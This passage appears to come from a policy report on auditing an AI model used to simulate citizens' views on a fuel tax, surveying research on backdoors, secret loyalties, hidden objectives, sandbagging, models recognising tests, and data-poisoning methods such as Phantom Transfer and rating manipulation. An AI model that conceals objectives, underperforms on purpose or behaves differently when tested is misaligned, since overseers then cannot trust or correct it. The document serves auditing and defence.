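A replay on a reference copy gives the same 1,000 answers, because the copy has the same weights. The hash matches, the sealed processor certifies the right program, and the Token-DiFR margins are close to zero. Twenty fresh runs average about 58%, with a standard error of 0.35 points, and further runs would reduce that error without correcting the wrong average.

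This agreement is no evidence against the bias, because re-running a biased model reproduces its results just as well as re-running an unbiased one. If the ministry thought there was a 5% chance of a hidden bias before the mirror runs, it should still think the chance is 5% afterwards.

In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret modifications to AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider systematic political bias the least worrying form of subversion. The bias shows up consistently, so evaluators can find it by asking the model many questions on sensitive topics. This should work for a model that praises one government whatever the question. It is harder to detect bias in artificial citizens' views on the fuel tax, because nobody knows what share of them would favour it under an unbiased model. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as neutral.

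They worry more about backdoors, which leave a model's behaviour normal until a trigger appears in the prompt. A model that favoured fuel taxes only when the prompt named the ministry's country would pass a general test for bias. They worry most about secret loyalties, where a model advances somebody's interests across many situations without a fixed trigger. They think current models cannot scheme in this way but may soon be able to.

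### Reading the weights

Anyone with the weights can see every number the model computes, but few of these numbers correspond to a single idea. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features", which people can often label (for example, "taxes" or "cooking"). Researchers can see which features are active when the model answers, and switch some off to see whether the answer changes.

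Current methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues. In their hypothetical example, auditors examine 30% of a model's computations and report finding no mechanism for deception, but there could be one in the other 70%. Feature labels can also mislead auditors, because the model may not use a feature with a suspicious label, while one with a harmless label may contribute to deception. Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors state how much they examined and with which tools.

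Even a careful explanation may be incomplete. In 2023, researchers published an account of how neural networks learn certain algebraic operations. A second group argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third group showed that both had left something out.

Interpretability methods can still reveal a planted objective under favourable conditions. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted three objectives in each of two open-weight models, Mistral and Qwen: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and inserting praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They looked for features in the part of each model's internal activity that features from a panel of reference models could not account for. The features they found were 5 to 22 times as active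 on text that showed the planted objective as on control text, and suppressing them eliminated the behaviour.

But the researchers already had prompts that brought out each objective, and they knew the reference models did not share it. The ministry has neither advantage. If the reference models also favoured fuel taxes, their features would presumably account for the bias, and the method would miss it.

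*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results from a different test. The researchers fine-tuned a small model 720 times, each time with a secret rule for making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, based on some of ten listed facts. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the model had learned to explain its rule truthfully, asking the model worked at least as well as using any tool that examined its internals. When the explanation was false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each fact influences the answer improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which follows a calculation through the model, gave no reliable benefit.

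Zhong and colleagues suggest that many tools mainly show what the model represents, which may not be what determines its decision. For example, a citizen's long drive to work would appear in the model's internal activity whether or not it affected the answer about the tax. The two studies are compatible, because recovering an exact rule from ten examples is harder than finding features that distinguish two sets of text.

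### The auditing game of 2025

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) is the best-known test of whether auditors can find a planted objective. Developers often train a chatbot to give answers that a second AI, the reward model, rates highly. Anthropic invented 52 flaws in such reward models, such as giving higher ratings to recipes with chocolate, even for an omelette. It taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 through synthetic documents, trained it to exploit 47 of them, and trained it never to reveal why. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly.

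Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Later, Anthropic gave each team one of the strange behaviours and asked them to find its cause and other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded. The decisive step was finding the small part of the training data that described the flaws. One researcher on the best team did this in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder.

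The fourth team failed. It could query the model but had no access to the weights or the training data, so its failure alone does not show which of the two mattered more, but Anthropic considers the data crucial.

How much interpretability contributed is harder to judge. An ordinary search of the training data for text about misbehaving AI systems found the revealing documents just as well as the sparse autoencoder did. But when the auditors started from an omelette recipe with chocolate, the search returned only more recipes, while some of the features active in the model were about flaws in reward models. Anthropic switched those features on and off and confirmed that they caused the chocolate to appear.

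Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that a real model's faults may not trace back to a small set of documents. The auditors also knew that something was wrong with the model, and its behaviour, such as putting chocolate in an omelette, was odd enough to notice. A manipulated simulation that reported 58% support for a fuel tax would not look suspicious.

*Diff Mining* (2026) later found traces of the same flaws by looking for tokens whose scores fine-tuning had changed. These included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appeared in another of the flaws. When the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, they found words for colours, which matched a flaw about answers in Spanish. To use this method in the fuel tax case, a checker would need a copy of the model from before the suspect training, which developers of proprietary models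 rarely publish.

### Later audits of altered models

Later audits had mixed results, even when the auditors had the weights. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each tool. It could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and one correct guess counted as success.

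With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the weights. It has another AI model write the openings of many texts, which the audited model then continues outside its usual role as an assistant. The tools that used the weights did worse than the three best tools that did not. They helped with some models but reduced success on those trained more strictly against confessing. One of them, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the models then admitted to faults they did not have.

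One of the 14 behaviours resembles a bias about fuel taxes: the model expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when it discusses specific legislation. On one version of this model, ordinary chat revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts, a sparse autoencoder in 8, and two of the black-box tools in 15 each. So auditors can find a bias about a single policy, at least in a model trained in a fairly simple way.

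The criterion for success was generous, however, because a ministry given ten guesses would still have to find out which was true. An investigator stronger than Haiku 4.5 might do better, but a bias that arose gradually during training might be harder to find than one researchers added at the end.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included honest models to see whether auditors would wrongly accuse them of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one can. One team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. In 160 person-hours, auditors with access to the models' internals classified only one correctly and accused all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected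 from guessing. Probes, the detectors that had done poorly on unfamiliar lies in an earlier study, gave false alarms here because some honest models had learned odd habits such as double negatives.

Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training as a precaution, although it improved some honest models too. The ministry cannot use it for the fuel tax, because it has no correct answer to train on.

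A narrow political loyalty is even harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful actions that would help one particular politician. The three main models did so in about 70% of conversations with such users and otherwise behaved normally. Five standard black-box techniques never revealed the loyalty to auditors who did not know which politician it favored, even if those auditors knew what kind of user triggered it. When auditors knew which politician it was, no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts.

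An auditor could test every combination of plausible beneficiary and trigger. With 30 of each and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 18,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger used no white-box methods, so their results do not show whether access to the weights would have helped.

| Audit | What the auditors had | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Training data | 3 of 3 teams |
| | No training data | 0 of 1 team |
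| Taylor and colleagues | Internals, but no permission to train the models | 1 of 5 models |
| | Permission to train the models | 2 of 5 models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of attempts |
| | Best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| | White-box tools | below 51.6% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Black-box access, politician unknown | 0% of attempts |
| | Black-box access, politician known | 0% to 17% |

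The rates are not directly comparable because the hidden behaviours and the criteria for success differ. But they give little reason to think that an auditor with the weights of a commercial model would reliably find a bias about a single tax.

### Rare behaviour and recognised tests

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *f* of requests, the formula for spot checks also gives the number of requests needed to see it at least once with 95% probability:

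$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

The checker needs about 3 million requests to test for a behaviour that occurs once in a million. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the checker would then have to find about three real cases among 30,000 false alarms.

An event that happens once in a million requests hardly matters in a survey of 1,000 citizens. In a longer simulation, with 1,000 agents that each act 50 times, it would occur in about one run in twenty. It could affect the result if one agent's action can influence many others, for example by starting a rumour about a fuel shortage.

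A greater danger is behaviour that is rare in tests but common in the simulation. If one in 100,000 test requests concerns fuel taxes, a checker needs about 300,000 requests to be reasonably sure of testing the subject once, while it comes up 1,000 times in the contractor's run. The checker should therefore test the model with the simulation's own prompts. In theory, though, a developer can hide a behaviour so well that no feasible test would find it.

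Using the simulation's prompts also helps because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can already do this. A model might answer a standard political-bias questionnaire even-handedly and still favour the tax when it plays a citizen.

A replay avoids this problem because it uses exactly the same text as the original run, but it also reproduces the bias. To expose it, the checker can change a detail that should not matter much, such as the name of the country. If support then falls from 58% to 50%, the developer should explain why. Lamerton and Roger used a similar control, comparing results for the real beneficiary with results for four other politicians. When they told the auditors everything, the standard techniques produced loyal behaviour in 18% of attempts for the beneficiary and 4% to 8% for the others.

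### The cost of mirroring a very large model

A mirror run on a very large model needs a lot of memory. Each weight takes one byte at 8-bit precision and two bytes at 16-bit precision. The table shows what a model with a trillion weights needs on Nvidia H100 GPUs, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

| Precision | Memory for the weights | GPUs, at least | Servers with eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
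| 8 bits | 1 terabyte | 13 | 2 |
| 16 bits | 2 terabytes | 25 | 4 |

The servers' spare memory is useful because the model also needs room for the text it is processing. If the original run used 16 bits, the checker should too, because using 8 to save money would introduce the same differences as a provider's quantized copy. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU per hour, four servers cost about $96 an hour.

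The amount of text depends on how much each agent reads. In a simulation of 1,000 agents over 50 steps, the program calls the model 50,000 times. If the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200 on each call, one run uses 110 million tokens. At $3 per million, that costs $330, and 20 fresh runs cost $6,600.

If each agent also rereads its whole history, and the history grows by 1,000 tokens per step, the average prompt has 26,500 tokens. One run then uses about 1.3 billion tokens and costs about $4,000, although a provider can avoid much of that cost by storing the results of earlier reading. For comparison, a search for a one-in-a-million behaviour with 3 million requests of 2,200 tokens each would cost about $20,000.

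A government that can buy access to the model can afford these sums, though a small university group might struggle to get the servers. The government can also afford to run the simulation on several other models, which could reveal a bias that a copy of the first model would reproduce.

### Running the simulation on other models

Banerjee and Aarne suggest in a footnote that governments buy AI systems from several developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so that employees can use one to check another's work. They reason that if someone compromises one developer, the others' models remain trustworthy. To check the fuel tax result, the ministry could run the same personas and questions on three more models. If those gave 49%, 50% and 51%, the original 58% would stand out.

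Unmanipulated models rarely agree so closely. The two models in Pew's comparison were about 30 points apart on some questions. Differences this large would hide an eight-point bias, and without the human answers nobody could have told which model was wrong.

The ministry could learn more by asking about related policies, such as parking charges and a tobacco tax. If the suspect model is usually 2 points above the others but 10 points above them on fuel taxes, the extra 8 points need an explanation. That gap might still come from an innocent difference in training, so the comparison can justify investigating the model but not accusing anyone of manipulating it.

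Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may share the same errors. Suppose that each of *k* models has an error with a standard deviation of σ, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

If σ is 12 points, the average of five models with independent errors has a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 9.3 points, and adding more models could not bring it below 8.5. The models' answers would also be closer together than if their errors were independent, so the ministry might mistake their agreement for accuracy when they share an error.

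The errors are likely to be correlated because developers collect much of the same public text, and many also train on text generated by other models. An attacker who posted malicious documents on widely read websites could therefore reach several developers at once without breaking into any of them, but could not control which documents survived each developer's filters. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

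The ministry therefore still needs data from real people. A survey of 400 randomly chosen adults has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is small enough to clearly distinguish a true level of 50% from 58%. Comparing the simulation with the survey would also reveal an error from a slanted persona or a bug, but not its cause. If the two match on the main version of the tax, the ministry could then use the simulation for what the survey did not cover, such as twenty variants of the tax.

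Surveys have limits too. People may misjudge how they will react, as the heirs in the Ernst & Young survey apparently did, and no survey can measure how much people will drive five years after a tax begins. For such questions, the ministry can compare the simulation with the effects of earlier taxes. But the model's training data may have described those effects, so a good match might reflect memorization and be weak evidence that the simulation can predict the effects of a new tax.

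### Auditing the training data and records

Auditors can also look for a planted bias by examining how the developer made the model. Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers record the source and date of all the data they collect, and which model wrote each piece of synthetic text. They also want a log of every filter and change applied to the data, signed copies of the model from different stages of training, and a rule that several people must approve any change to a dataset. An auditor could then look for a batch of articles about fuel taxes that one employee added late in training.

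The auditing game showed how useful such access can be. Lamerton and Roger tested a cheaper version by asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate 100 random training conversations for signs of a problem.

| Share of conversations that were poisoned | Conversations with the highest rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Each sample of 100 probably contained about twelve, six or three poisoned conversations, so fewer than half of them received the highest rating. Finding one is enough to start an investigation. But these conversations openly encouraged violence or sabotage on a politician's behalf, and a well-argued article in favour of a fuel tax would look much less suspicious.

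Filtering is harder in the much larger datasets that developers use for the first stage of training. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor and a filter removes 99.9% of malicious documents, an attacker needs to post 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that these would make up about 0.0003% of the training text for a model with 5 trillion weights. They assume that 250 documents would also be enough for a model that size, which is hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment.

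Some ways of poisoning training data use no suspicious text. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack, Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned data even when given an exact description of how the attack worked. In another attack, the model infers both the trigger and the harmful behaviour from examples that seem harmless, so neither appears in the training data. If a developer trains on user ratings, attackers can also prompt its public chatbot to give biased answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up.

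The records may be incomplete. Training is not fully repeatable, so an auditor cannot train the model again to confirm that the recorded data produced the published weights, and storing a full record of every step may take too much space. If the developer's leaders wanted the bias, they could have left the relevant data out of the records. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls, and they recommend storage that nobody can alter afterwards. Such storage would prevent the developer from changing existing entries, but it would not reveal that data had been left out.

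A bias can also arise without any wrongdoing. If most articles about fuel taxes on the public web happen to support the taxes, the model may learn to favour them too. An auditor could check complete and accurate records and find nothing improper, and the simulation's result would still be 58%.
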